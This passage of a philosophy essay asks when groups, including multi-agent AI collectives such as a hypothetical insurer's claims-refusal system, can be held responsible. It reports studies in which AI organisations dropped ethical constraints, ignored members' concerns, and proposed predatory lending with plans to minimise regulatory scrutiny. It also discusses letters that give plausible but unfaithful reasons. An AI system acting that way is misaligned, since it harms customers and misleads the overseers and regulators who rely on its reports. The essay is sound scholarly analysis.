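For a group to be responsible over and above its members, it needs capacities over and above theirs. Knudsen wants to explain these capacities without supposing that a group is a mysterious extra thing. He treats it as a complex dynamical system, meaning a set of interacting parts whose joint behaviour nobody could predict from the parts alone. The members influence and constrain one another, so they use their capacities differently from how they would in another arrangement. The pattern across the whole group has to differ, though some individuals might have felt or done the same anyway.

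This is harder to believe about empathy than about the mood of a crowd. Knudsen cites a well-known experiment by Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin, in which people who witnessed an emergency looked to one another for guidance, saw that nobody else was acting, and concluded that there was no emergency. This suggests that whether people notice that someone needs them depends partly on the group they are in. Knudsen acknowledges that the finding is open to interpretation and that he knows of no studies on how group membership affects empathy in moral dilemmas. The experiment also concerns a group that dampened its members' responses, so it does not show that a group can empathise.

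A group's capacity is softly emergent if the group has it through members' capacities of the same functional kind. When each person's anger feeds on everyone else's, the crowd is angrier than the same people would be apart, but the anger is still located in them. A capacity is firmly emergent if the group has it through members' capacities of a different kind, so that the group can exercise it independently of theirs. In Margaret Gilbert's account of group guilt, for example, the members jointly commit to feeling guilty as a single body, and then require one another to think and act as guilty people would, although no member has to feel guilty. If people happen to have the same feeling without influencing one another, the group has no emotion of its own.

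Groups also differ in how they are controlled. In a self-organised group, the group's behaviour arises from many linked processes, and no single member directs it. Under top-down control, one component, such as a board, directs the rest. Knudsen suspects that monists accept only one form of group agency because they assume that a group needs top-down control to have attitudes of its own.

This difference affects who is to blame when a group does wrong. People who merely act alongside one another have shared responsibility, and all the blame is divided among them as individuals. A self-organised group has joint responsibility, so people blame both the group and its members as parts of it. Collective responsibility belongs to a group independently of its members. Knudsen associates it with top-down control and conjectures that people hold such a group responsible by blaming the component that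 controls it. Oddly, blaming a company would then mainly mean blaming its board, which is hard to tell apart from blaming some of its members.

Knudsen's *Groups and Second-Person Competence* (2025) gives a more exact test for whether a capacity belongs to a group. Being part of the group must dispose the members to use their own capacities in the relevant way across a suitably broad range of situations. The members must also keep adjusting to one another and to changes in the world. Firing at the same time does not make several gun owners a group launching an attack, since they might all have fired anyway. A group can influence its members through a formal decision procedure, which Knudsen calls explicit programming. It can also influence them through tacit norms, shared stories and the spread of emotion, which he calls implicit programming.

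The later paper also sets stricter conditions for an accountable group. The group must be able to sympathise, act on its sympathy, and have attitudes such as guilt towards its own conduct. Sympathising means understanding roughly what it is like to be in another person's situation and having feelings and inclinations that aim at that person's good. Knudsen imagines a team in an adventure race that rescues a drowning child only because a judge is watching. The team does the right thing but slights the child by doing it out of vanity. An AI agent that can work out what a person needs and act on it might meet the 2023 condition if empathy requires no feeling, but it would also need emotions to meet the 2025 condition.

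### Objections from monists

Scanlon thinks that a group can be a target of blame only if it has procedures for making institutional decisions. Without them, saying that a group has an attitude can only mean that most of its members have it, which he calls "just stereotyping". The worry is serious, because someone who disdains a crowd may be condemning a frightened bystander for what other people shouted. Knudsen replies that Scanlon assumes group attitudes require top-down control. Members of a self-organised crowd can produce an attitude in one another that they would not have had separately, so attributing it to the crowd means more than that most members have it. This answers the objection in principle, but the difficulty remains in practice, because someone watching a march usually can't tell how the marchers would have felt on their own.

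Scanlon's requirement rests on the view, which he shares with Smith, that people are responsible only for attitudes that respond to their judgments. Knudsen gives the example of Mike, whose parents abandoned him as a child and who beats his partner in fits of jealousy. Mike knows that this is wrong and has spent years in therapy without success. Knudsen thinks that others may rightly disdain him for acting on this disposition, even though it is beyond his rational control. Smith's remarks on obsessive-compulsive disorder suggest a reply. If the beatings are as unconnected to Mike's judgments as a compulsion would be, disdain seems misplaced, and readers who still feel it may do so because they doubt that the beatings are that unconnected.

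The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that if a group's constitution makes it incapable of taking in and processing moral reasons, it has no obligations and cannot be blameworthy. She says the same of children who cannot process such reasons. Knudsen agrees that such a group isn't accountable, but he denies that this exempts it from responsibility altogether. He discusses Hannah Arendt's portrait of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi functionary who managed the deportation of millions of Jews to extermination camps. On Knudsen's reading, Eichmann judged as his organisation judged, and this drowned out his own conscience. Others still expect him to justify what he did, which they would not expect of a child. This contrast with a child is easier to accept for Eichmann, who had a conscience, than for an organisation that never had one.

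In *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, Piovarchy (2023) rejects Collins's requirement without adopting pluralism. He argues that a group agent is blameworthy when its action reflects an objectionable evaluative judgment, even if the group could not have recognised the moral reasons against the action or avoided it. Attributionism is closer to Smith's view, because it bases blame on what an agent counts as a reason. Despite its name, it is not a theory of attributability as a separate relation.

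Piovarchy challenges the conditions that List and Pettit set for responsible group agents. The agent must face a morally significant choice, have the understanding and evidence needed to judge the options, and control which one it takes. Piovarchy imagines a company whose founders wrote its constitution so that it can't consider reasons that favour the environment. ACME Co., his example of a company with this kind of defect, destroys the rainforest, pollutes the groundwater and bribes officials to get away with it. It seems to fail List and Pettit's conditions, since it can neither weigh the alternative properly nor choose it. Yet to Piovarchy, the villagers who live there seem right to blame ACME even after they learn about the defect. He compares it with Wonka Co., which poisons a river because it doesn't know what its waste does and has no reason to check. Wonka's action expresses no view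 about the people who drink the water, whereas ACME knows that its pollution will harm the villagers and doesn't treat this as a reason to stop.

Knudsen could agree that ACME is responsible and that the villagers may disapprove of its judgment, but he would regard resentment as misplaced. Piovarchy thinks outrage is also fitting, because he takes blame to be a protest against the attitude that the wrong expressed. A protest can address the rest of the moral community, so its target doesn't need to be able to feel guilty. He adds that people are often cautious about blame because it causes pain, which a group agent without consciousness can't feel. This makes it less worrying to blame ACME wrongly, but it doesn't show that ACME is to blame. For that he relies on the contrast with Wonka, which might instead be explained by the villagers' anger at ACME's founders. Piovarchy accepts that the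 founders may be blameworthy too, but sees no need to explain the intuition away once a principle supports it. The alternative explanation is just as tempting for the claims collective, because the insurer's staff designed it.

Piovarchy also thinks that an immoral decision is, other things being equal, more blameworthy if all the voters supported it than if 51 per cent did, because it is more fully the group's own. But a procedure that regularly overrides the members' votes can increase the blame, because it is a stable part of the group and functions like a bias. If the results are haphazard, the group is less of an agent and less responsible. A coordinator that often refused treatments against the assessors' votes could therefore make the claims collective more blameworthy if the refusals formed a pattern, or less blameworthy if they were haphazard.

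Knudsen also considers whether aberrant groups call only for Strawson's objective stance. He answers that having a reactive attitude means granting its target some say in how agents ought to use the capacity in question. Someone who disdains a rally protests against its values, treating them as a rival view of what matters. Someone taking the objective stance may dislike the result just as much, but doesn't see it as making any claim about how to behave. This clearly distinguishes the two attitudes, but doesn't show that the reactive attitude is the right one to take towards a mob. Knudsen accepts that his reply ultimately depends on how people experience their moral emotions.

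Another objection to joint responsibility is that it is unfair to members. Suppose one of Held's five strangers calls on the others to act and they do nothing. Knudsen's theory allows people to blame all five, including the one who spoke up. Knudsen replies that when people blame someone as a group member, their judgment applies only within that group and need not extend to the person's own character. He also defines blame broadly, so that believing it would be appropriate for someone to feel guilty counts as blaming them. The stranger who tried to help should feel bad about the group's failure, and others would be suspicious if he shrugged and said that he had done all he could.

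It isn't obvious that the stranger should feel guilt rather than the regret any witness might feel that nobody saved the victim. In the later paper, Knudsen answers that regret is appropriate for him as an individual, and guilt as a member of a group that could have succeeded. The stranger might even feel proud of his own actions and guilty about the group's. Knudsen leaves open whether this account fits people's intuitions better than one that excuses the stranger entirely. The account is the weakest part of his case, because it implies that people should feel guilty for a failure they did everything they could to prevent.

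### Single machines

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) draws on Shoemaker's theory to show how people might hold AI systems responsible. He focuses on how people direct their practices of holding others responsible, and he thinks many of these practices can adapt to AI. He doesn't claim that machines have the moral agency of a human being. On what he calls the natural picture of moral agency, only fully functioning adult humans truly have it.

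Tigard proposes that people can hold a machine accountable through sanctions. He says that a punished machine may suffer consequences even if it cannot experience suffering as a person would, and he connects sanctions with an AI system's moral development. He expects them to work less well on a system that surpasses human intelligence. Accountability of this kind requires much less than Shoemaker's, which by 2015 required empathy, because a machine can change its behaviour after a penalty without understanding anyone's point of view. Tigard acknowledges that his mechanisms fall short of the robust responsibility people ascribe to one another, and that a justification based on consequences will not satisfy everyone.

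Champagne replies in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* that holding a machine responsible does not make it responsible. He imagines a tourist in China whom officials falsely accuse of spying. The tourist says truthfully that he doesn't know where a secret briefcase is, but a spy would say the same, and after a television broadcast over a billion people blame him. Their blame cannot give him the knowledge he lacks. Champagne argues that robots likewise lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy, and that no social practice can supply those states.

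The argument is convincing against anyone who thinks that blame alone makes its target responsible, but Tigard doesn't take that position. He describes a spectrum between the view that holding someone responsible comes first and the view that responsibility is an objective property, and he commits to neither end. Champagne thinks this misdescribes the choice, because people who hold someone responsible normally believe they are recognising a fact about that person. His example supports this point, but it does not establish that robots lack the relevant mental states, which he assumes and would need to argue for separately.

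Champagne also considers machines that explain themselves, which bears on answerability. He accepts that these explanations may clarify a robot's goal, but denies that they show the robot knows why it is pursuing that goal. Engineers can build a robot in which some components do the work and others generate the explanations, and the components people trust most may not be the ones that contribute most to performance. The claims collective is divided in a similar way, since the agent that writes to the patient took no part in the vote.

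Champagne's challenge also applies to Knudsen, because he too starts from how people react. But Knudsen treats these reactions only as provisional evidence and then asks whether the group has the capacity that each relation requires. His conditions can therefore show that people are wrong to react to some groups as they do.

### Three AI collectives

Knudsen's two papers concern groups of people, so applying his conditions to AI collectives extends his view. Suppose the insurer could organise its claims agents in three ways. In the swarm, twenty assessors each decide their own files after reading one another's recent decisions and notes. Over several months they start treating any gap in the paperwork as a sign of fraud, although none of them would do this working alone. In the pipeline, five agents work in sequence. The first extracts the diagnosis, the second finds the matching billing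 code, the third compares the price with a limit, the fourth marks the request as approved or refused, and the fifth writes the letter. Each has only its own task, and they share no goal. The third arrangement is the original claims collective.

| AI collective | Attributability | Accountability | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm | Possible, if its shared suspicion counts as a care | Unlikely | Doubtful |
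| Pipeline | No | No | No |
| Claims collective | Depends on whether its decisions express a stable outlook | Only if it can treat the patient's need as a reason, and perhaps not even then | The strongest candidate |

The swarm is self-organised, and its suspicion is emergent because the assessors would judge differently apart. But the suspicion is only softly emergent, so it can consist only of what the assessors themselves have. Cares are emotional, so if the assessors feel nothing, the swarm has at most a tendency that works like a care, and Knudsen doesn't discuss whether that would be enough. A joint commitment would require the group to make judgments as a group. The swarm resembles one of Knudsen's informal group psychopaths, a company whose employees have so absorbed the value of maximising profit that moral concerns no longer come up at work. But each assessor can give reasons only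 for its own decisions, and none of them can give reasons for a policy of suspicion that none of them adopted. The swarm is also unlikely to be accountable, because nothing in the arrangement enables the assessors to act together on a patient's need.

The pipeline fails at an earlier stage. Influence runs in one direction, and each agent would treat a given input the same way whatever the others were doing, so the agents lack the mutual regulation from which a group capacity could emerge. The second agent might still surprise the pipeline's designers by misreading the first agent's abbreviations and refusing a whole class of patients. That would be a fault in how the parts fit together, with no group-level care or judgment behind it. Only shared responsibility could apply, and if none of the five agents is individually responsible, no responsibility remains to attribute to the pipeline.

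The claims collective has a procedure for making decisions, which is what Scanlon requires. Its judgment is also fairly independent of its members' judgments, since combining votes differs from assessing a file. If it could in principle cite the reasons that justified the refusal, it meets Knudsen's condition for answerability. Collins would also ask whether it can take in moral reasons. If neither the assessors' instructions nor the voting rule lets the patient's suffering count against a refusal, the collective is a group psychopath in Knudsen's sense, and he would allow disapproval of it but not resentment. Changing the instructions might satisfy Collins, but it would not meet the 2025 condition for accountability, which requires sympathy and guilt.

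The claims collective is also under top-down control, so Knudsen's conjecture implies that people would hold it responsible by targeting the component in charge. Within the collective, that component is the coordinator, which never assesses the patient's file. If the staff who control its voting rule count as the controlling component instead, the appropriate targets of the patient's disapproval are people outside the AI collective.

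## When an action is attributable to an AI collective

The refusal letter comes from the claims collective, but the refusal may reflect a quirk of one assessor, the character of the language model that all the agents run on, the wording of their instructions, or the insurer's attitude to sick people. Applying Knudsen's condition for attributability to AI agents requires a way to distinguish the group's own cares and commitments from these other influences.

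List gives a reason to think that a group's action is at least its own. A person's visual cortex, cerebellum and muscles all contribute to what she does, but none of them is the agent of her actions. This would be true even if a device that was itself an agent replaced her cerebellum. A group agent's actions likewise depend on its members without being theirs. List cites Virginia Held's point that a description of an organised group has to include how its members decide, not just who they are. He also requires that the group's own beliefs and goals made the difference to what it did. If the coordinator refused a treatment because a file failed to load, the refusal would be more like a spasm than a choice and would not express anyone's values.

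An action can belong to a group and still reveal little about the group's character. To find out what a pattern of refusals reveals about that character, the insurer could change one thing at a time and see whether the pattern changes. Neither List nor Knudsen proposes such tests for AI agents, so the following table extends their theories.

| If the refusals mainly express | Then they should |
|---|---|
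| One assessor | Become rarer when the insurer replaces that assessor |
| The underlying model | Be just as common when one copy of the model decides the same files alone |
| The instructions | Change when staff reword the instructions |
| The insurer | Follow what its staff want, because they keep adjusting the agents to get it |
| The collective | Survive new members and new wording, but become rarer when the agents decide separately |

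An action can reflect the character of more than one party. If a callous insurer writes callous instructions and a collective consistently acts on them, the collective may be callous too. A collective's character can also be hard to detect. A charity full of kind people may itself be kind, but an observer would struggle to tell its kindness from theirs.

### A refusal that most of the assessors oppose

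Suppose the policy is to refuse a request if and only if a cheaper treatment would work (p) and the patient can safely wait (q). Each assessor votes on both p and q, and the coordinator refuses the request if p and q each get a majority.

| | Would a cheaper treatment work? (p) | Can the patient safely wait? (q) | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor 2 | Yes | No | No |
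| Assessor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three assessors would approve the treatment, yet the collective refuses it. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. It arises because a group can either vote on the premises and derive its conclusion from the results (the premise-based procedure) or vote directly on the conclusion, and the two methods sometimes give different results. List's example is a court with three judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. All three therefore think he is not liable, but each premise has majority support, so under the premise-based procedure the court finds him liable.

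With only two questions, the claims collective can't refuse a claim when all three assessors favour approval. Majorities for both p and q need at least four yes votes in total, and if no assessor accepted both, there would be at most three. So at least one assessor must accept both and favour refusal. If the policy added a third condition, the collective could refuse even if all three assessors favoured approval.

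A direct vote, however, would make the collective's judgments inconsistent. The collective would approve the treatment while holding, by majority, that a cheaper one would work and that the patient can wait, and in that case the policy calls for a refusal. List draws on the general result that no democratic group can follow the majority on every one of several logically connected questions in all possible cases and remain consistent. To stay coherent, a group must sometimes depart from what most of its members think. The refusal is therefore decent evidence that the claims collective has its own judgment about this patient.

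It is less clear that the refusal shows a value, although the premise-based procedure does lean towards refusal. Compared with a direct vote, it can turn an approval into a refusal but never the reverse. Whenever a direct vote would produce a refusal, at least two assessors accept both p and q, so the premise-based procedure refuses as well. It also refuses in cases like the one in the table, where a direct vote would approve.

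Suppose, for illustration, that each assessor answers each question correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If a cheaper treatment would work but the patient cannot safely wait, the premise-based procedure wrongly refuses about 9.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.9 per cent for a direct vote. If a cheaper treatment would work and the patient can safely wait, the policy calls for a refusal, but the premise-based procedure wrongly approves about 19.7 per cent of the time, compared with 29.5 per cent for a direct vote. In this example, the premise-based procedure saves the insurer money but wrongly denies treatment to some patients whom a direct vote would have approved.

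Some philosophers might call this a value of the collective. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) quotes the philosopher Hess, who holds that a corporation's structure embodies "a logically coherent set of commitments about fact and value" that reliably guides what it does. A structure that reliably puts the insurer's money ahead of the patient's safety might seem to embody such a commitment.

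But the lean towards refusals depends on the policy as well as the procedure. If the policy called for a refusal whenever either p or q was true, the same procedure would approve more requests than a direct vote. The procedure produces extra refusals only in combination with this policy, and the insurer's staff chose the combination. A till that always rounds up also reliably brings in extra money, but that doesn't show that the till values profit. On this evidence, the judgment is attributable to the collective, but the value is attributable to whoever chose the procedure and the policy.

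The case for a collective value would be stronger if the lean toward refusal also appeared where the rules leave the coordinator a choice. The coordinator might treat missing test results as a sign that the patient can wait, or ask for a second vote after approvals but never after refusals. If it had the power to change the procedure, it might keep the procedure even after learning that patients were getting worse. It would be hard to explain all of these choices as side effects of how votes are counted.

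### Experiments with groups of language models

Two research teams have tested whether groups of language models judge or act differently from single models. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, 2025) gave models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. When working alone, a model rated how acceptable the harmful act was from 1 to 7. When working in a group, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree, and then each copy reflected on the discussion privately. The study covered GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

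Models were more willing to accept harm for a greater benefit when they were in a group. Across all six models, being in a group made the odds of a higher rating about 1.4 times as great (0.31 on a log-odds scale). The effect was concentrated in personal dilemmas, in which the agent harms someone directly, where the odds were about 1.8 times as great (0.594). In impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save many, ratings did not change significantly. Estimates for individual models ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, which shifted significantly only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

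This is good evidence that discussion with copies of itself changes what a model endorses, but weak evidence that the groups had an outlook. The change differed between models. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a moral rule when that had the best consequences, while Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to some choices with the worst consequences. The paper's suggestion that some groups became more impartial is also doubtful. It reports a pooled rise in equal concern for everyone, but its individual estimates are negative for five of the six models. Willingness to use harm as a means rose significantly in five models.

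Keshmirian and colleagues also report no test of whether a group kept its new leaning when it moved on to something else. The shift is best described as a repeatable but passing effect of discussion, which is not evidence of the group's character.

The second study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to finding a collective outlook. It compared single agents with organisations of agents running on the same model, using the same 12 tasks. In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy had to solve a client's business problem. Each problem was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In the other two, a software team had to build a program, such as one that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging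 them. The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director or web-search intern and emailed one another. The researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and asked it to simulate the discussion, so that role-playing alone would not explain a difference between the single agent and the organisation.

They scored the results for business value and ethics. For the consultancy, the ethics score measured adherence to the published principles that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on a seven-point ethics scale. This was partly because single agents refused the job more often. With refusals removed, the gap was still 2.27 points, or 1.59 standard deviations, which is very large by the usual conventions. Human raters also judged the organisations' proposals less ethical,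 by 0.87 standard deviations, in a sample of 74.

In a summary published under the same title, Shen and colleagues describe a task in which a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent declined to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The AI organisation proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It added compliance plans meant to minimise regulatory scrutiny.

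The bank did not ask the organisation to ignore ethics. The managers divided each task into parts, and agents working on a narrow part tended to drop any constraint missing from its description. When some agents raised ethical concerns by email, others ignored them and then left them out of later messages. This looks more like character than the lean in the voting procedure does, because the organisation continues as before when its own members object. It also passes some of the tests in the table above. A single copy of the model didn't behave this way, and the difference between a single copy and an organisation depended little on structure across 90 organisations that varied in size, roles and connections.

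It depended much more on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in agentic work, the consultancy's ethics penalty fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty also fell from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but it stayed at about 0.142 in a news recommendation task. GPT models showed a difference in only some scenarios. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so the effects may differ in size in current systems.

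Shen and colleagues therefore found a fairly stable tendency in one type of organisation built on certain models. They ran each task many times, but did not follow a single organisation through different tasks to see whether it kept the same priorities. The tendency is also harder to interpret because it is a lack of concern. People do call someone callous for lacking a concern, and the inquiry into the *Herald of Free Enterprise* found something similar in the ferry company's sloppiness. But a callous person usually notices the suffering he ignores. In the AI organisations, the agents who noticed the ethical problem were often not the ones who shaped the proposal, so it is unclear whether the organisation as a whole noticed it.

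### Copies of one model

If all five claims agents run on one model, one could argue that the character belongs to the model and the collective adds nothing. The online post *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* lends this some support. It describes agents on a shared software project that were so alike that they generally took the same actions in the same situations, so if one would do something bad, the others would too.

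The objection holds for some versions of the claims collective. A discursive dilemma can arise only if the assessors disagree. If three copies read the same file under the same instructions and cast identical votes, a direct vote and the premise-based procedure give the same result, which one copy would also have reached alone. The assessors will disagree more often if the insurer gives them different instructions, or if chance variation in the models' output leads them to read the file differently.

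The objection is mistaken as a general claim, though. Keshmirian and colleagues used copies of a single model in each group, and the groups still gave different ratings from the model on its own. Shen and colleagues also kept the model the same and found a much larger difference. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the broader point that a group may lack properties its members have, or have properties none of them has. Its examples are dangerous capabilities and whether people can monitor and correct a system. These aren't character traits, so the case for collective values rests on the experiments.

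### Values that the designers chose

Courtenage accepts that a machine may choose its actions, but he argues that its designers have already determined the beliefs and desires on which it bases the choice. He compares this to covert manipulation, which relieves a person of responsibility for a choice that somebody else secretly influenced. People design companies too, but he makes an exception for them because their decisions depend on human members, who can choose freely.

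His argument would therefore excuse the claims collective, which has no human members. A mixed collective might qualify for the exception, but the exception would fit poorly if the only human member signed whatever the agents decided, because that person would contribute very little of the free choice on which it relies.

The argument is about control, which Courtenage treats as a condition for praise and blame, but attributability requires less. JoJo's father brought him up to be cruel, but on Watson's view the cruelty is still JoJo's. Similarly, the collective's values could be its own even if the insurer's staff gave them to it. The comparison with manipulation is also imperfect, because a manipulator typically overrides or bypasses values that his victim already has, and a new collective has none.

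Designers who can keep changing a collective's values pose a bigger problem for attributability than designers who only chose them at the start. The insurer's staff can reword the assessors' instructions whenever they like. If editing one sentence overnight turns a stingy collective into a generous one, its earlier stinginess towards the patient reflected the staff more than the collective.

Courtenage allows that machines could be responsible under what he calls weak design, which is abstract and high-level enough to leave them the freedom they need. An instruction to refuse whenever p and q are true leaves the claims collective little freedom, but it would have a great deal if it were told to spend the insurer's money sensibly. If it then developed a habit of refusing any request with a gap in the paperwork, people could not so easily trace the habit back to the designers.

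The manipulation objection does not apply well to the organisations that Shen and colleagues tested. Anthropic had trained the underlying model to follow certain principles, and the organisations departed from them more than the model did on its own. Clients asked the organisations for profit, but they asked the single agents for it too. The organisations' disregard for ethics did not come from a value that Anthropic had chosen for them.

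### How long a collective has to last

A person's character normally shows over years, but an AI collective may exist for only one decision. The insurer could start five new agents for each request and shut them down when the letter goes out, without passing on any memory of the case. Commitments in Hess's sense have to guide action reliably, and it is hard to see how they could do that in a group that acts only once.

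The roles, instructions and voting rule of such a collective may stay the same for years and outlast its agents, much as a company's structure outlasts its staff. If a group's decision method is part of what it is, as Held's point suggests, there is some reason to say that the same collective handles every file. The underlying model also stays the same until the insurer upgrades it. The move from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 nearly removed the ethics gap in two of the three settings, so an upgrade might leave the insurer with a collective that has the same name but a different character.

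A group may not need to last long for an action to be attributable to it. On Knudsen's account, a rally that lasts an afternoon can express hatred of a minority if it has the relevant disposition, meaning that it would have been just as hostile to other members of that minority if it had met them. Short-lived groups mainly pose a problem of evidence, since nobody can hold the same rally again to test for that disposition.

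AI collectives are easier to study in this respect because researchers can repeat the same task many times. Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. The insurer could give its collective the patient's file a hundred times with small changes, such as a more expensive drug or a patient in more pain. If the collective refused more often when the drug was more expensive, regardless of the patient's pain, that would be good evidence of a disposition.

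The repeat runs would, however, use a hundred collectives built to one design, so their shared disposition would belong first to the design and to each collective only as a copy of it. Knudsen's condition does not obviously rule out a disposition that comes from a shared design, but this origin makes it harder to say that the refusal expresses this collective rather than its designers' choices.

### Who found the enzyme system

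A dispute in autumn 2026 raised the same questions about an apparent achievement. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching a DNA database and found an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Part of the system looks like CRISPR, the source of a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents collected more than 200,000 enzymes of one kind, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20 of them.

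Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company said that people supplied the initial prompt and did the later lab work, while the agents judged for themselves which candidates were interesting. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) also reports that the AI made the discovery mostly on its own.

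Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery attributed to Anthropic's AI "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work, kept in a private Claude account. He doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately took it. He thinks it more likely that the search relied more on human direction and earlier knowledge than claims of an autonomous discovery suggest. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, also reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them.

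Other scientists disagreed about how much the agents had contributed. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who said such systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". He pointed out that four of the six authors of the scientific paper were senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought something had changed, because an agent had taken a broad direction and then judged for itself what mattered in the data.

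Mestre's claim to have been first matters for scientific credit, but it doesn't settle attributability, because two people can find the same thing separately and each discovery can express the finder's own curiosity. It matters more who decided which of the 3,500 candidates deserved attention, because that decision reflects a view about what is interesting in biology. If the scientists' prompt described the kind of pattern to look for, the view was largely theirs. If the view came from Claude's training, it belongs to the underlying model, and any copy would probably have shared it.

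The collective of 950 agents has the weakest claim to the discovery. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent spotted the repeats by eye. If the others searched separate parts of the data without influencing one another's judgments, they were an aggregate, and having so many of them only made the search faster. The collective would have a better claim if the agents had compared candidates and argued about which 20 to keep, since the final list might reflect standards that no single agent had applied. Anthropic could test this by giving the same prompt to one agent with much more time. It could test how much the scientists contributed by giving the same agents a prompt written by someone who isn't a biologist.

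Anthropic sells access to Claude, so it benefits when people credit the discovery to Claude rather than to Anthropic's biologists. The insurer would also benefit if the patient attributed the refusal to the agents rather than to its staff. Both companies therefore have an interest in emphasising their agents' independence, so prompts, logs and repeat runs are better evidence of that independence than the companies' own descriptions.

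## When an AI collective can answer for its reasons

According to the letter, the claims collective refused the treatment because a cheaper one would work. Suppose the patient writes back to ask whether that was the real reason, and adds that she took the cheaper drug last year and it didn't work. An AI agent can easily write a courteous reply, but it may not answer her question.

### Four things she might be asking for

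A demand for reasons can be a demand for any of four things, which people often run together.

| What the patient gets | What it tells her | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A causal explanation | What made the refusal happen | A page of test results failed to load |
| A justification | What speaks in favour of refusing | Cheaper drugs usually work for this condition |
| The operative reasons | Which considerations produced the refusal | Most assessors thought that a cheaper treatment would work, and most thought that she could wait |
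| A revision | Whether the decision changes once its reasons turn out to be bad | The collective approves the treatment after learning that the cheaper drug failed |

Operative reasons are among the causes of a decision, though most of its causes aren't reasons. The page that failed to load helps to explain the refusal, but nobody would cite it in favour of refusing. A justification may have played no part in the decision. A lawyer who joins the insurer a year later could write an excellent defence of the refusal without knowing why anyone made it. An operative reason may also fail to justify the decision, as when an official admits that he refused a request because he wanted to go home. An insurer that gives in to everyone who complains twice will change many decisions without considering any reasons.

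Researchers who study language models make a similar distinction. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) contrasts faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how a model reached its decision, with plausible ones, which need only sound reasonable to people. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts the steps a model writes down as faithful only if they influence its conclusion, the conclusion depends on them, and they include every factor that mattered. A letter could contain only true statements and still be unfaithful if it left out that the drug's price had tipped the vote.

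### What Smith, Shoemaker and Pettit require

For Smith, the collective is answerable for the refusal only if it reflects the collective's own judgments about what counts as a reason. The collective must have refused for reasons, but it doesn't have to be able to report them, because on her theory people are answerable even for attitudes whose reasons they have forgotten. A claims collective could therefore be answerable without having an agent that writes letters. Smith also doesn't require the collective to change its mind, since someone who clings to a bad reason is still answerable for it.

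Shoemaker's 2015 theory also requires an answerable agent to be able to weigh the reasons on both sides and to regret a bad judgment, which inclines it to revise that judgment. If nothing about the patient's past treatment could count against a refusal, the collective would fail this condition even if its letters were perfectly accurate. The theory comes close to requiring revision, though an agent able to revise its judgments need not do so every time.

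Philip Pettit, who wrote *Group Agency* with List, emphasises conversation more. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* (2017), he argues that people can talk with a corporation much as they talk with one another. It speaks through people it authorises, and it can make commitments that others expect it to live up to. If a bank's spokesman explains that it refused a loan because the applicant had no job, and she then finds one, the bank has to reconsider or give her a different reason, because otherwise the spokesman's explanation would not commit it to anything.

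The letter therefore matters for what happens afterwards. A reason that the letter-writing agent made up could become binding if the coordinator reopened every case in which a patient refuted the stated reason. Pettit could count such a collective as conversable, at least from then on. Smith would ask what judgments the original refusal reflected. A causal explanation alone would satisfy none of the three philosophers.

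### Reasons that no member holds

A person who explains why she did something is also the one who decided to do it, but in the claims collective, the agent that writes to the patient never votes. This alone doesn't prevent the collective from answering. A press officer can answer for a company if its managers tell her their reasons and stand by what she says.

The letter-writing agent's knowledge depends on how the insurer's staff have set it up. If it receives only the patient's file and the word "refused", it will look for a reason that fits the file, perhaps a missing test result that no assessor noticed, which is at most a justification. If it also receives the coordinator's tally of votes, it can report the collective's operative reasons. Asking a single assessor would not work as well. In the split vote described earlier, assessor 2 thought that the patient could not wait and favoured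 approving the treatment. It could truthfully report its reasons, but they would be reasons for a decision that the collective did not make.

Assessor 1 accepted both of the policy's conditions in that vote, so at least one member shared all of the collective's reasons for refusing. With a third condition, the collective could refuse even if no assessor accepted all three, as in List's court case. An accurate letter would then list all three findings in support of a decision that every assessor thinks is wrong.

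List would see nothing improper in this, because on his view the group's judgments are its own. But it puts the patient in a strange position. She needs to change only one assessor's mind about one condition it accepts, but no assessor needs persuading that she should have the treatment.
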